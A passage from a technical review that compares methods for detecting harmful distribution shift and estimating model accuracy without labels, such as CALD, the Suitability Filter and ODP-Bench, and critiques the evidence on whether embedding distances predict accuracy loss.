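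Making the wrong assumption can be worse than making none. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* describes a model that predicts which users of a music service will cancel. Recorded activity can fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to cancel, or because a fault in joining two data tables enters zeros for people who are just as active as before. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, a performance measure that ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cancellations and false alarms.

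| What changed | Assume no loss | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting assumes that the users have changed. Optimal transport, as used here, matches new records to old ones and keeps the old labels, which is right only if the way data is recorded has changed. Each method works well when its assumption holds. When both changes happened at once, assuming that performance had not changed gave a more accurate estimate than either method.

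### Combining a distribution signal with a confidence signal

In response to the sceptics, Nguyen and colleagues propose testing whether a shift reduces accuracy instead of whether the data has changed. Their test is for tabular foundation models such as TabPFN and TabICL, which take a table of labelled rows and some new rows, and predict the new rows' labels without further training.

Their distribution signal comes from a method called CALD, which works as follows:

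1. Set aside some labelled source rows, called the anchor set.
2. Run the model on a batch of new rows and record its predictions.
3. Train the model's last layers for 50 steps, both to predict the anchor labels correctly and to contradict the recorded predictions.
4. Measure the prediction loss on the anchor set.

If the new rows resemble the source, the two training goals conflict because similar rows need opposite answers, and the anchor loss stays high. If the new rows lie elsewhere in embedding space, training can change the old predictions there without affecting those on the anchor set, and the anchor loss falls. Nguyen and colleagues repeat the procedure with 50 batches of source data to get a baseline, and raise an alarm if the loss for the new batch is in the lowest 5% of that range.

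CALD mostly detects change, whatever its effect. In a two-feature test much like the bank example, it hardly reacted when the data moved 0.7 standard deviations along the decision boundary, but moves of 2.1 and 7.1 raised the alarm even though they were harmless. Nguyen and colleagues therefore add a confidence signal:

$$\mu = \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\big[p(\text{correct label})\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\big[\text{confidence}\big].$$

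The combined test raises an alarm only if CALD raises one and $\mu$ exceeds a threshold. In the bank example, a calibrated model would have a $\mu$ of 0 for the older borrowers, 0.25 for the poorer ones and −0.25 for the richer ones, which matches the loss of accuracy in each case.

The match is not always so good. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is 75% confident in every yes/no answer. It gives the correct label an average probability of 0.625 ($0.75^2 + 0.25^2$), so $\mu$ is −0.125 even when nothing has shifted. The difference of confidences, which Guillory and colleagues used, avoids this problem because it compares one average confidence with another.

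Nguyen and colleagues prove that $\mu$ tracks the loss of accuracy under three main assumptions. First, the model is well calibrated on the source. Second, the target is a mixture of source data and data so remote that the model makes the same prediction for all of it. Third, the model's confidence in that prediction matches how often it is correct. The second assumption is an idealisation, as they acknowledge, and nobody can check the third without target labels.

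The signals were tested on 15 datasets with TabPFN, and a shift counted as harmful if accuracy fell by more than about 4.8 points. The table shows the average results for each group of datasets.

| Alarm rule | Silent on harmless shifts | Alarm on harmful shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution signal only | 50% | 80% |
| Confidence signal only | 76% | 97% |
| Both signals required | 83% | 77% |

The confidence signal did better overall alone than combined with CALD. Requiring an alarm from CALD as well cut detection from 100% to 37% on PACS, the collection of photographs and artwork, and from 98% to 29% on heart-disease records. Nguyen and colleagues emphasise that adding the confidence signal to CALD removes many false alarms with little loss of detection. CALD detected more of the shifts on both datasets when the team tuned its learning rate for each one, but the tuning used examples of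 the shifts CALD was meant to detect.

Some of the false alarms are also debatable. On the bank-marketing dataset, the confidence signal raised the alarm every time. These alarms count as false because the loss was only 4.4 points, but a company that cares about a loss of that size would want to know about it.

The combined test cannot detect concept shift. It also raises no alarm when the model is confidently wrong about the new data, because $\mu$ is then small regardless of what CALD detects.

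### The Suitability Filter

Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, test directly whether accuracy has fallen by more than a margin $m$ that the company chooses in advance. They compute 12 scores from a classifier's outputs, such as its confidence, entropy and largest logit. On labelled source data, they fit a logistic regression to predict from these scores the probability that an answer is correct. They then estimate accuracy on a dataset by averaging these probabilities.

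The filter then compares the estimate for the target, $\hat\mu_T$, with the estimate for source test data, $\hat\mu_S$:

$$t = \frac{\hat\mu_T + m - \hat\mu_S}{\sqrt{s_T^2/n_T + s_S^2/n_S}},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the predicted probabilities and $n$ is the number of inputs. The starting hypothesis is that accuracy has fallen by more than $m$. If $t$ is large enough to reject this at the 5% level, the filter returns "suitable", and otherwise "inconclusive".

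Suppose the estimates are 85% for the source and 82% for the target, the margin is 5 points, and both standard deviations are 0.2. With 1,000 inputs in each sample, $t$ is 2.2, above the cut-off of about 1.65, so the filter approves the model. With 100 in each, $t$ is 0.7 and the result is inconclusive. The filter requires evidence that the drop is smaller than the margin before it approves a model, unlike ordinary shift detection, where a small sample makes it easy to miss a problem.

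Pouget and colleagues tested the filter, with a margin of zero, on satellite images, microscope images of cells and online comments. On satellite images from later years, 91.9% of its decisions were correct, and it approved 1.8% of the cases where accuracy had fallen. A filter that never approved anything would have been correct about three quarters of the time. Across nearly 29,000 runs on satellite images, accuracy fell by more than 3 points in about 8,400, and the filter approved none of those. This result is encouraging, but the runs are far from independent because they reuse 46 overlapping sets of images and three trained copies of one model. On the later images, a single score, the energy of the logits, did about as well as all 12 scores together.

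The filter limits wrong approvals to 5% only if the regression is calibrated on both the source and the target. On satellite images, the regression often overestimated target accuracy, and the error tended to grow as the true accuracy fell. This did little damage with a margin of zero, because the filter could still detect a fall that the regression underestimated. With a positive margin, it can lead to wrong approvals. If the true accuracy drops from 85% to 77% but the regression estimates 81%, the apparent loss is 4 points, and a filter with a 5-point margin will approve the model given enough unlabelled data. When Pouget and colleagues tried a 5-point margin, they found that poor calibration led to more wrong approvals.

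The filter also misses concept shift, and Pouget and colleagues exclude label shift from its scope. It tests only average accuracy, so it can fail to detect serious harm to a small group. If accuracy falls from 90% to 60% for 5% of users, the average falls by only 1.5 points. Several of the filter's scores need raw logits, so a company cannot use it as published on a model that returns only text.

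Pouget and colleagues suggest correcting the margin with a small labelled sample from the target. In the example, the sample would show that the regression overestimates target accuracy by 4 points, so the margin would shrink from 5 points to 1 and the model would no longer pass the filter. But with 100 labels, the correction itself could easily be off by 3 or 4 points, and the test doesn't account for that. The corrected estimate is also close to what the company would get by counting the correct answers in the labelled sample.

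## Whether larger distances go with larger accuracy losses

The bank example proves that larger distances do not always go with larger accuracy losses, but it does not show how often the two are mismatched. A company could still rely on distances if larger ones usually went with larger losses over many real shifts. Reported correlations between distance and loss of accuracy range from 0.93 down to −0.44, where a positive value means that accuracy fell more at larger distances. Much of that range comes from differences in study design.

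### Strong correlations

The highest figure comes from tabular data. In *TABMF*, Kamel, Atienza and colleagues (2026) train a network to turn a whole table of labelled rows into one vector. They start from TabICL or TabPFN, the tabular foundation models mentioned earlier, and train on pairs of random samples from synthetic tables. The network learns to give similar vectors to two samples of the same table and dissimilar vectors to samples of different tables.

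They then took nine tasks from TableShift, a collection that provides source data, naturally shifted target data and published accuracies for many models. For each task, they measured the cosine distance between the source and target vectors, which depends only on the angle between them. The rank correlation between this distance and the average drop in accuracy was 0.933 for the TabICL version and 0.917 for the TabPFN version.

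| Task | Average accuracy drop (points) | Source rows | Target rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments (online tutoring) | 35.2 | 8,192 | 1,906 |
| FICO HELOC (home-equity loans) | 28.3 | 278 | 6,914 |
| College Scorecard | 11.3 | 8,192 | 1,352 |
| Hypertension | 8.2 | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Hospital readmission | 4.9 | 4,287 | 8,192 |
| Diabetes | 4.5 | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Food stamps | 2.6 | 8,192 | 8,192 |
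| Income | 2.2 | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Unemployment | 1.9 | 8,192 | 8,192 |

With nine points, a rough 95% confidence interval for the first correlation runs from 0.71 to 0.99. The points are also not fully independent. The last three tasks come from the same US census survey, and hypertension and diabetes come from the same health survey, so the nine points come from only six data sources.

Sample size may also have inflated the result. The three tasks with the largest drops are the only ones with fewer than 2,000 rows on one side, and small samples tend to look farther apart even when nothing has shifted. Ranking the tasks by the size of their smaller sample, without measuring any distance, gives a correlation of 0.80 with the accuracy drop, which is higher than four of the seven encoders achieved in Kamel and colleagues' main comparison. Kamel and colleagues trained their own encoders to ignore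 differences between random samples of a table, so sample size may affect them less. Drawing 278 rows for every sample would show how much of the correlation remains.

Kamel and colleagues compute the vectors from the labels as well as the inputs, so a company with an unlabelled workload couldn't use this method. A company with labels for even the smallest target sample here, 1,352 rows, could measure the model's accuracy directly to within about 1 point. The use of labels may also explain the high correlation, because vectors computed from labels can reflect concept shift.

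The FusionSQL study reports similarly strong correlations without target labels. Pham and colleagues compared the accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B with the distance between its embeddings of the training and test data. The correlation was −0.889 for the transfer from Spider to BIRD and −0.906 for WikiSQL to Spider, so accuracy losses grew with distance in both. Each correlation covers a single transfer, so its points are presumably different samples of the same target benchmark.

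On other transfers, which Pham and colleagues call distant but easy, accuracy stayed high and fell much less as the distance grew. They attribute this to the variety of FusionSQL's training data, but FusionSQL is the evaluator, and its training data doesn't affect the text-to-SQL model's accuracy. A simpler explanation is that some unfamiliar questions are easy, as one would expect in the move from BIRD to single-table WikiSQL.

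Within one hard transfer in the FusionSQL results, a single distance accounts for about 80% of the variation in accuracy. FusionSQL's own estimates use three distances and 30,000 training subsets, yet they account for only 28% to 49% (their correlation with true accuracy was 0.53 to 0.70). The difference between steep and flat transfers may also explain this gap, because an evaluator that has to serve every transfer cannot predict with certainty whether a new one will be steep or flat.

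### Counterexamples

Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, looked for test sets at nearly equal distances from the training data. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and tested it on copies with noise, blur and other corruptions.

| Measure | Distance of first set | Accuracy (%) | Distance of second set | Accuracy (%) |
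|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance | 223.36 | 61.06 | 224.04 | 46.99 |
| MMD | 87.63 | 66.53 | 88.35 | 47.73 |

An evaluator that used only the Fréchet distance would have to give nearly the same estimate for both members of the first pair, so it would be off by at least 7 points on one of them. For the MMD pair, the error on one member would be at least 9.4 points.

These pairs show that distance does not determine accuracy, but they are compatible with a strong correlation between the two. If accuracy had a standard deviation of 15 points over all the corrupted sets and a correlation of −0.9 with distance, the accuracies would still scatter around the fitted line with a standard deviation of 6.5 points. The gap between two sets at the same distance would have a standard deviation of 9.2 points, so gaps of 14 and 19 points would be easy to find among dozens of sets.

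Xie and colleagues propose measuring how well the classes separate in the target data instead. They group the target embeddings by predicted label and compute

$$S = \log \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} m_j \lVert \bar\mu - \mu_j \rVert^2}{k-1},$$

where $m_j$ is the number of inputs with predicted label $j$, $\mu_j$ is their average embedding, $\bar\mu$ is the average of all the embeddings and $k$ is the number of classes. Take 100 photographs, half labelled "cat" and half "dog", with group averages 4 units apart. Each average is 2 units from the centre, so the score is $\log 400$, or 5.99. If blur moves the averages to within 2 units of each other, the score falls to 4.61.

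This score had an $R^2$ of 0.972 with accuracy on the corrupted CIFAR-10 images. It does not use the source data, so it is not strictly a shift descriptor. Doubling the number of inputs adds 0.69 to the score, so comparisons need datasets of equal size.

The largest distance can go with no loss of accuracy. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, studied PathGen-CLIP, a network that matches microscope images of tissue with written descriptions. It classifies an image by comparing it with a description of tumour tissue and one of normal tissue. Three hospitals with the same type of scanner supplied 33,560 reference images. Two other hospitals, numbered 4 and 5, each used a different scanner.

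Guan and Zhou drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each outside hospital and measured each batch's distance from the reference images. They divided each distance by a baseline, the average distance for batches drawn from the reference images. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network gives a random tumour image a higher tumour score than a random normal image. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The last row of the table gives average confidence, converted from their confidence index.

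| | Hospital 4 | Hospital 5 |
|---|---|---|
| MMD and Wasserstein distance (multiples of baseline) | about 25 | about 25 |
| Mahalanobis distance (multiples of baseline) | about 130 | about 270 |
| Change in AUC | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |
| Change in average confidence (points) | −2.5 to −3 | +4.5 to +6 |

Hospital 5 is twice as far from the reference images as hospital 4 by Mahalanobis distance, yet performance rose slightly at hospital 5 and collapsed at hospital 4. The fourth measure, a classifier trained to separate outside images from reference images, could not rank the hospitals because it separated them almost perfectly for both.

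Confidence moved in the right direction at both hospitals, and Guan and Zhou recommend using it alongside distances. The size of the change is a less reliable guide, since a 3-point fall in average confidence would suggest a mild problem, while a drop of a quarter in AUC is severe.

The distances were measured from reference images that were not the network's training data, so they may differ from the distances to the training data itself. The network did slightly better at hospital 5 than on the reference images, so hospital 5 may be closer to the training data than the reference images are. The multiples of the baseline also depend on the number of images per batch, because the baseline shrinks as batches grow. If the Mahalanobis measure compares average embeddings, as the very large multiples suggest, batches of 500 would have a baseline about three times as high. Hospital 4 would then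 score about 40 instead of 130, with the same images and the same loss of accuracy. Whether an alarm set at 100 times the baseline goes off would therefore depend on how many images the hospital collects before each check.

In one study of detectors of AI-written text, losses were larger at smaller distances. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, trained five neural networks to distinguish ChatGPT's answers from human ones. They tested these detectors on 200 answers from each of five other language models, for two question sets, HC3 and ELI5. They measured how far each model's answers were from ChatGPT's in the embeddings of one network, DeBERTa-v3, and correlated these distances with the fall in the detectors' AUC.

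| Distance | Correlation with loss, HC3 | Correlation with loss, ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | −0.30 | −0.44 |
| Wasserstein distance | −0.37 | −0.32 |
| Fréchet distance | −0.37 | −0.32 |

Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how poorly one distribution approximates another, and here both are treated as bell-shaped. Only its correlation on ELI5 was statistically significant ($p = 0.027$). Baidya and colleagues included the Fréchet distance as a check on the Wasserstein distance, but in their bell-shaped version it is the square of the Wasserstein distance, so the two always rank the models in the same order.

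On HC3, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B had the two smallest Fréchet distances but caused the largest losses. Baidya and colleagues suggest that text very close to ChatGPT's may be the most confusing. That seems an odd reason for a ChatGPT detector to fail, since such text should look even more like its training examples. The direction of the shift is a more natural explanation. A detector has to separate AI text from human text, so a small shift towards human writing makes an answer harder to classify than a large shift away from it. Measuring the distance to the human answers as well would test this.

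The losses in this experiment were small, at most 0.085 in the HC3 results that Baidya and colleagues list, so there was little loss for a distance to predict. Performance fell much further when the questions changed. The DeBERTa detector trained on HC3 had an AUC of only 0.50 to 0.61 on ELI5, whichever model wrote the answers. The correlations cannot reflect that drop because the team computed them separately for each set of questions.

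### Shift in user prompts

The studies so far concern tasks with definite correct answers. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, looked at ordinary requests to a chatbot. Their data comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who received free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing what they wrote. They kept the first prompt and answer from 479,000 English conversations, and created three kinds of shift:

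- **Time.** They divided the period from April 2023 to May 2024 into 12 blocks with equal numbers of prompts. They trained on earlier blocks and tested on a later one.
- **User group.** They formed eight groups according to how early people started using the service and how many prompts they sent per day.
- **Place.** They compared nine cities and regions, including California, Moscow and Tokyo.

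This gave 192 combinations of training and deployment data: 64 for time, 56 for user groups and 72 for places. For each combination, Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned two copies of the same language model, one on the training data and the other, called the oracle, on data that included the deployment period, group or place but not the test prompts. Both copies answered the same 100 test prompts from the deployment data, and GPT-4o picked the better answer to each. The loss rate is the share of prompts on which it picked the oracle's answer. They did this with three base models: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama3-8B.

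They measured the shift in four ways, using 1,000 prompts from each side:

- **MAUVE** sorts the embeddings of all the prompts into clusters and compares how the two samples spread over them. It is near 1 when the samples match and near 0 when they hardly overlap.
- **The Δ-score** is the probability that a random deployment prompt is more typical of the training data than a random training prompt is. It is 0.5 without a shift and lower with one.
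- **Perplexity** rises as the fine-tuned model assigns lower probabilities to the deployment prompts.
- **BLEU** measures how many sequences of one to four words the samples share, so a lower score means a larger shift.

MAUVE and the Δ-score use embeddings from the last layer of the model under test, averaged over tokens. The table gives averages over the three models. The last row is for pairs of random samples from the whole collection, and gives the value of each measure when there is no shift.

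| Shift | MAUVE | Δ-score | Perplexity | BLEU | Loss rate | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.0100 | 0.24 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.0075 | 0.49 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.0186 | 0.16 | 88% | 1% |
| None (random samples) | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.0086 | 0.57 | – | – |

(Perplexity as they define it cannot be less than 1, so the printed values must be on some other scale.)

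Seegmiller and Preum describe shift and loss as correlated, but do not report a correlation coefficient for any of the four measures. Their averages give little support for this. The difference between user groups is the smallest of the three shifts by all four measures, yet its loss rate is twice the rate for the shift over time. Measured by perplexity, different user groups are closer together than random samples are.

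However, the comparison between kinds of shift is not entirely fair. For shifts over time, the oracle was trained on every block up to and including the test block, so most of its training data could come from the same blocks as the ordinary model's. If the test block is the last of the 12 and the ordinary model was trained on the first 11, only about a twelfth of the oracle's data is new. For shifts between user groups or places, all of the oracle's data comes from the target group or place, which gives it a much larger advantage.

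Distances seem to predict losses better within one kind of shift. As the time between training and deployment grows, MAUVE falls and the loss rate tends to rise. Places show some of the same pattern. Prompts from Tokyo and California are unusually similar, with a MAUVE score of 0.54, and a model trained on Tokyo's prompts has a loss rate of 77% on California's, compared with an average of 88% over all places. But shifts over time also have an average MAUVE score of 0.54, and their loss rate is only 44%.

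The loss rates are also too noisy to show how well a measure predicts them. With 100 prompts, a loss rate of 44% has a standard error of 5 points. The standard deviation of the loss rates across the time settings is also 5 points, so chance alone could produce about as much variation as the study found. Averaging over many settings with the same time gap reduces the noise enough to show the trend, but no measure could predict the individual results well.

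The loss rate also measures how often the judge preferred the oracle's answer, however slight the difference, rather than how much accuracy was lost. Seegmiller and Preum call the study's main result, an average loss rate of 73%, a large drop in performance. For shifts over time, two equally good models would each have won about 41% of the comparisons, so a loss rate of 44% is only a small disadvantage. If deployment prompts are simply harder, both copies do worse and the loss rate may not change, although users would notice the worse answers.

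### One kind of shift or several

Distances tracked accuracy loss best where a single kind of shift grew stronger. Suppose blur lowers a classifier's accuracy by 10 points for each unit of distance, and a change of colour lowers it by only 2. The same distance would then correspond to a different loss depending on the kind of shift.

| Distance | Accuracy with blur (%) | Accuracy with colour change (%) |
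|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 88 |
| 2 | 70 | 86 |
| 3 | 60 | 84 |
| 4 | 50 | 82 |

The correlation between distance and accuracy is −1 within each kind of change, but −0.52 across all eight points. At a distance of 4, the best straight line through all the points predicts an accuracy of 66%, which is 16 points off for both kinds of change.

FusionSQL's correlations near −0.9 were measured within single transfers, and Deng and Zheng's correlation of −0.91 comes from a single family of edits. The clearest trend in user prompts comes from shift over time alone. The failures mostly involve different kinds of shift: two unrelated scanners, five language models that behave differently, or a mixture of corruptions. This fits Guillory and colleagues' earlier finding that a line fitted to the Fréchet distance worked on new synthetic corruptions but not on natural shifts.

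The nine tabular tasks are an exception, since they cover several very different shifts and still have a correlation of 0.93. The labels in the vectors or the differences in sample size may explain this. It would be useful to repeat the test with the target labels hidden.

If the company with a text-to-SQL model monitors one database over time, and the questions drift gradually in one direction, it could reasonably fit a line to past distances and accuracies. But the relationship it finds for a hospital's database may not apply to a bank's.

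### The choice of embedding and distance

Changing the encoder can change the result completely. On the same nine tabular tasks, with the same cosine distance, the seven encoders in Kamel and colleagues' main comparison had these correlations with the accuracy drop:

| Encoder | Correlation |
|---|---|
| TABMF, built on TabICL | 0.933 |
| TABMF, built on TabPFN | 0.917 |
| TabICL without further training | 0.850 |
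| PyMFE (hand-chosen statistics) | 0.733 |
| Dataset2Vec | 0.617 |
| TabPFN without further training | 0.583 |
| Neural Statistician | −0.150 |

Kamel and colleagues caution that nine tasks are too few to show that one encoder is better than another. The gap between the first two encoders is roughly one extra swap of neighbouring tasks in the ranking, but the difference between 0.933 and −0.150 is harder to dismiss. If they had tried only the Neural Statistician, they might have concluded that distance is unrelated to accuracy.

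For shifts in user prompts over time, the average Δ-score was 0.496 with Llama3-8B's embeddings, which is almost no shift, and 0.405 with Qwen2.5-14B's embeddings for the same prompts. The models' loss rates were nearly equal, though, at 44% and 45%. A distance computed from a model's own hidden layers therefore doesn't necessarily reflect how much the model's performance drops.

Distances can also disagree when the embeddings are the same. Pham and colleagues give their three descriptors and the distance between means for four text-to-SQL transfers:

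| Transfer | Fréchet | Mahalanobis | Sliced Wasserstein | Distance between means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SParC → CoSQL | 0.79 | 6.05 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Spider → BIRD | 0.88 | 3.15 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| BIRD → WikiSQL | 2.10 | 2.40 | 1.70 | 0.29 |
| WikiSQL → Spider | 4.92 | 5.41 | 1.25 | 0.32 |

Pham and colleagues treat the move from SParC to CoSQL as staying within one domain. It is the smallest of the four shifts by the Fréchet and sliced Wasserstein descriptors, but the largest by the Mahalanobis descriptor and the distance between means. A claim that accuracy falls with distance could therefore be true for one distance and false for another on the same four transfers. This supports FusionSQL's use of several distances, but it also means that researchers who try many distances can probably find one that fits a handful of shifts.

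### The number of independent shifts

Most of these studies have far fewer independent shifts than data points. The 20 batches from hospital 4 differ only by random sampling, so they show what happened at just one hospital. A correlation over all 40 of Guan and Zhou's batches would suggest very strongly that larger Mahalanobis distances improve performance, but it would rest on data from only two hospitals.

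| Study | Data points | Separate shifts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamel and colleagues | 9 tasks | 6 sources of data | Correlation with loss of 0.93 |
| Pham and colleagues, hard transfers | Samples within a transfer | 1 per transfer | Correlations with loss of 0.89 and 0.91 |
| Xie and colleagues | Corrupted versions of one test set | 14 types of corruption | Accuracies 14 and 19 points apart at nearly equal distances |
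| Guan and Zhou | 40 batches | 2 hospitals | Loss only at the nearer hospital |
| Baidya and colleagues | 25 pairs of detector and language model per question set | 5 language models | Correlations with loss of −0.30 to −0.44 |
| Seegmiller and Preum | 192 settings | 12 periods, 8 user groups, 9 places | Loss rises with shift over time, but not between kinds of shift |

The significance test for the AI-text detectors assumes that all 25 pairs are independent, but the five detectors share the same five distances. With five independent points, only a perfect ordering would be significant at the 5% level. The negative correlations are therefore weak evidence that larger distances go with smaller accuracy losses, but they are evidence against a strong relationship in the expected direction.

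The strong positive results have the same weakness. A correlation of −0.906 within the transfer from WikiSQL to Spider may be very reliable for new samples of Spider's questions, but it is weak evidence about a third benchmark. The evidence supports using distance to follow a familiar shift as it grows, but not using distance alone to compare unrelated shifts.

### An experiment that could settle the question

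A better test would treat each new database, hospital or company as one data point. If the true correlation between distance and loss is 0.5, a study needs about 29 independent shifts to have an 80% chance of detecting it. For a correlation of 0.3, it needs about 85.

Much of the necessary data already exists for text-to-SQL. BIRD has 12,751 questions about 95 databases, or about 134 per database. The answers in its test set are not public, but dozens of databases remain. Researchers could fine-tune a model on Spider, freeze it and measure its accuracy on each BIRD database. With 134 questions, the measured accuracy would be off by about 3.5 points on average, which is acceptable if the true accuracies vary by 10 or 20 points.

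They would also need to choose the layer and the distances before looking at the results, and to use the same number of questions from every database. Some databases should be unfamiliar but easy, because if every distant database is also hard, they cannot tell whether accuracy fell because of distance or difficulty. They could create such cases by writing simple single-table questions about BIRD's more unusual databases.

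The researchers could then fit an evaluator on all the databases except one, predict the accuracy on the one left out, and repeat this for every database. They should compare the errors with those of two simple alternatives: guessing the average accuracy of the other databases, and fitting a line to the model's average confidence. If adding distances to confidence did not reduce the error, a company would have little reason to compute them for this purpose. If it did, the researchers should next repeat the test with other models and with private databases, which have their own unwritten business rules.

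## Whether the estimates hold on natural shifts

Deployment data changes when it comes from new hospitals, cameras or users, or from later years. Researchers mostly develop accuracy estimates on artificial changes such as blur and noise, which are easy to make and don't alter the labels. A method that estimates accuracy well on one kind of shift may not do so on the other, as Guillory and colleagues found with the Fréchet distance.

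### ODP-Bench

The broadest test so far is *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, October 2025), which ran 10 methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. All but two of the datasets contain images. Seven of the methods appear earlier in this report: ATC, the difference of confidences, the nuclear norm, the matrix norm, COT, COTT and the class-separation score. The other three are neighbourhood invariance, which counts how often a predicted label stays the same after small alterations to the image; agreement, which estimates accuracy from how often different models give the same answer; and MDE, which uses an energy score computed from the logits.

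For each dataset, Yu and colleagues ranked the models by a method's score and by their true accuracy, then calculated Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. They call a method effective on a dataset if the correlation exceeds 0.7. Some earlier papers compared only models with the same architecture and mostly reported correlations above 0.95. ODP-Bench mixes architectures, which makes the models harder to rank but is closer to a real choice between models.

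The table gives averages calculated from the published correlations, with the number of datasets in brackets.

| Shift | Nine methods | ATC | Agreement | COTT | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial corruption (4) | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Image style (5) | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| Data collection (8) | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Camera location (3) | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
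| Worst subgroup (3) | −0.06 | 0.22 | 0.04 | −0.85 | 0.42 |
| Other natural shifts (6) | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.41 |

The second column leaves out MDE because its correlations are negative on 23 of the 29 datasets, including −0.83 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. A score that reliably ranks models backwards is useful once someone reverses its sign. But MDE's negative correlations lower the published averages, which makes the easiest datasets look harder than they are.

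Yu and colleagues conclude that most methods do well on corruptions and generally fail on natural shifts. The correlations range from 0.996, for Agreement on ImageNet-V2, a natural dataset collected by imitating the original ImageNet's procedure, to −0.960, for COT on one of the subgroup datasets. "Generally fail" is too harsh for the best methods, since ATC and Agreement each pass the 0.7 mark on 16 of the 25 datasets without artificial corruption, while the nuclear norm passes it on only five.

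The gap between corruptions and natural shifts is also much larger for the models trained on CIFAR-10 than for the ImageNet models. The nine methods average 0.92 on corrupted images and 0.57 on natural shifts for the 57 CIFAR-10 models, compared with 0.63 and 0.57 for the 109 ImageNet models. One likely reason is that ODP-Bench uses all five strengths of corruption for CIFAR-10 but only the strongest for ImageNet. Yu and colleagues found that neighbourhood invariance ranked models less well as corruption grew stronger. The methods may therefore seem to work better on artificial shifts partly because the tests include mild ones.

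### Why some rankings come out backwards

Each of the three subgroup datasets tests only a group on which models tend to do badly: waterbirds shown on land, blond men, or women whose chest X-rays show illness. All the examples in such a group have the same label, which violates COT's assumption that the target has the same mix of labels as the source.

COT can give a more accurate model a lower estimate. Suppose a quarter of the source birds are waterbirds, and the target contains only waterbirds. A perfect model labels every target picture "waterbird", but COT compares these predictions with the source labels, three quarters of which are "landbird", and so estimates an accuracy of 25%. Another model relies on the background and confidently labels three quarters of the target pictures "landbird". Its predictions match the source mix, so COT estimates 100%, although its true accuracy is 25%.

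Other methods fail instead because models trained on celebrity photographs learn to associate blond hair with women, and then misclassify blond men with high confidence. Yu and colleagues, who point this out, checked whether having only one class was the problem by testing five methods on single classes of PACS, where there is no such misleading association. The average correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79, so the five methods can work on one class at a time.

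The exact figures for subgroups are uncertain. The 30 models for each dataset cover only six combinations of architecture and starting weights, with five copies of each, and the test set of blond men has only 180 photographs.

### A more hopeful benchmark

Deng and colleagues, also in October 2025, compared 12 output scores and found that the nuclear norm performed best. They followed one model across datasets and also ranked models on 13 shifted datasets, where the nuclear norm had the highest average correlation, 0.88, compared with 0.76 for ATC. In ODP-Bench, ATC did better than the nuclear norm, with an average of 0.68 compared with 0.46.

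Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of datasets. Deng and colleagues did not include the three subgroup datasets, for example. But the two benchmarks also disagree on datasets they share:

| Target data | Nuclear norm, ODP-Bench | Nuclear norm, 12-score comparison | ATC, ODP-Bench | ATC, 12-score comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.26 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet sketches | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
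| ImageNet renditions | 0.33 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| ObjectNet (unusual views) | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| DomainNet (six styles) | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| iWildCam (new cameras) | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Camelyon17 (new hospital) | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.11 |

(The table omits CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2. Deng and colleagues report identical correlations to three decimals on both for four of their scores, which is very unlikely for two different sets of images.)

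The choice of models is the most likely explanation for the ImageNet rows. ODP-Bench uses 109 models from the software library Torchvision, while Deng and colleagues collected 180 from another library, TIMM, and also considered 90 models that match images with text. This choice can have a large effect. In ODP-Bench's tests on PACS, changing only the training method raised the matrix norm's correlation from 0.49 to 0.79.

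Training methods can also change how confident a model is. Label smoothing, for example, trains a network not to give any answer a probability of 1, so a newer model may be more accurate than an older one but less confident. The nuclear norm would then rank it too low. ATC sets a separate threshold for each model on source data, which corrects for much of this. That may be why ATC does equally well on ImageNet-V2 in both benchmarks while the nuclear norm does not.

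The performance measure for iWildCam also differs. Deng and colleagues use macro-F1, which gives every species equal weight, while ODP-Bench uses accuracy, which depends mostly on the common species.

The nuclear norm's average $R^2$ of 0.98 measures how well it tracks a single model's accuracy across datasets, most of which are synthetic. For ImageNet, 95 of the test sets were corrupted and six were natural. The natural sets lie close to the line fitted on the corrupted ones, which is encouraging, but Deng and colleagues don't report errors in percentage points for them.

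Yu and colleagues also warn that $R^2$ can be misleading. On paintings from PACS, MDE had an $R^2$ of 0.88 even though it ranked the models in nearly the reverse order, with a Spearman correlation of −0.91. On photographs from Office-Home, a few very inaccurate models gave the matrix norm an $R^2$ of 0.91, although its rank correlation was only 0.48.

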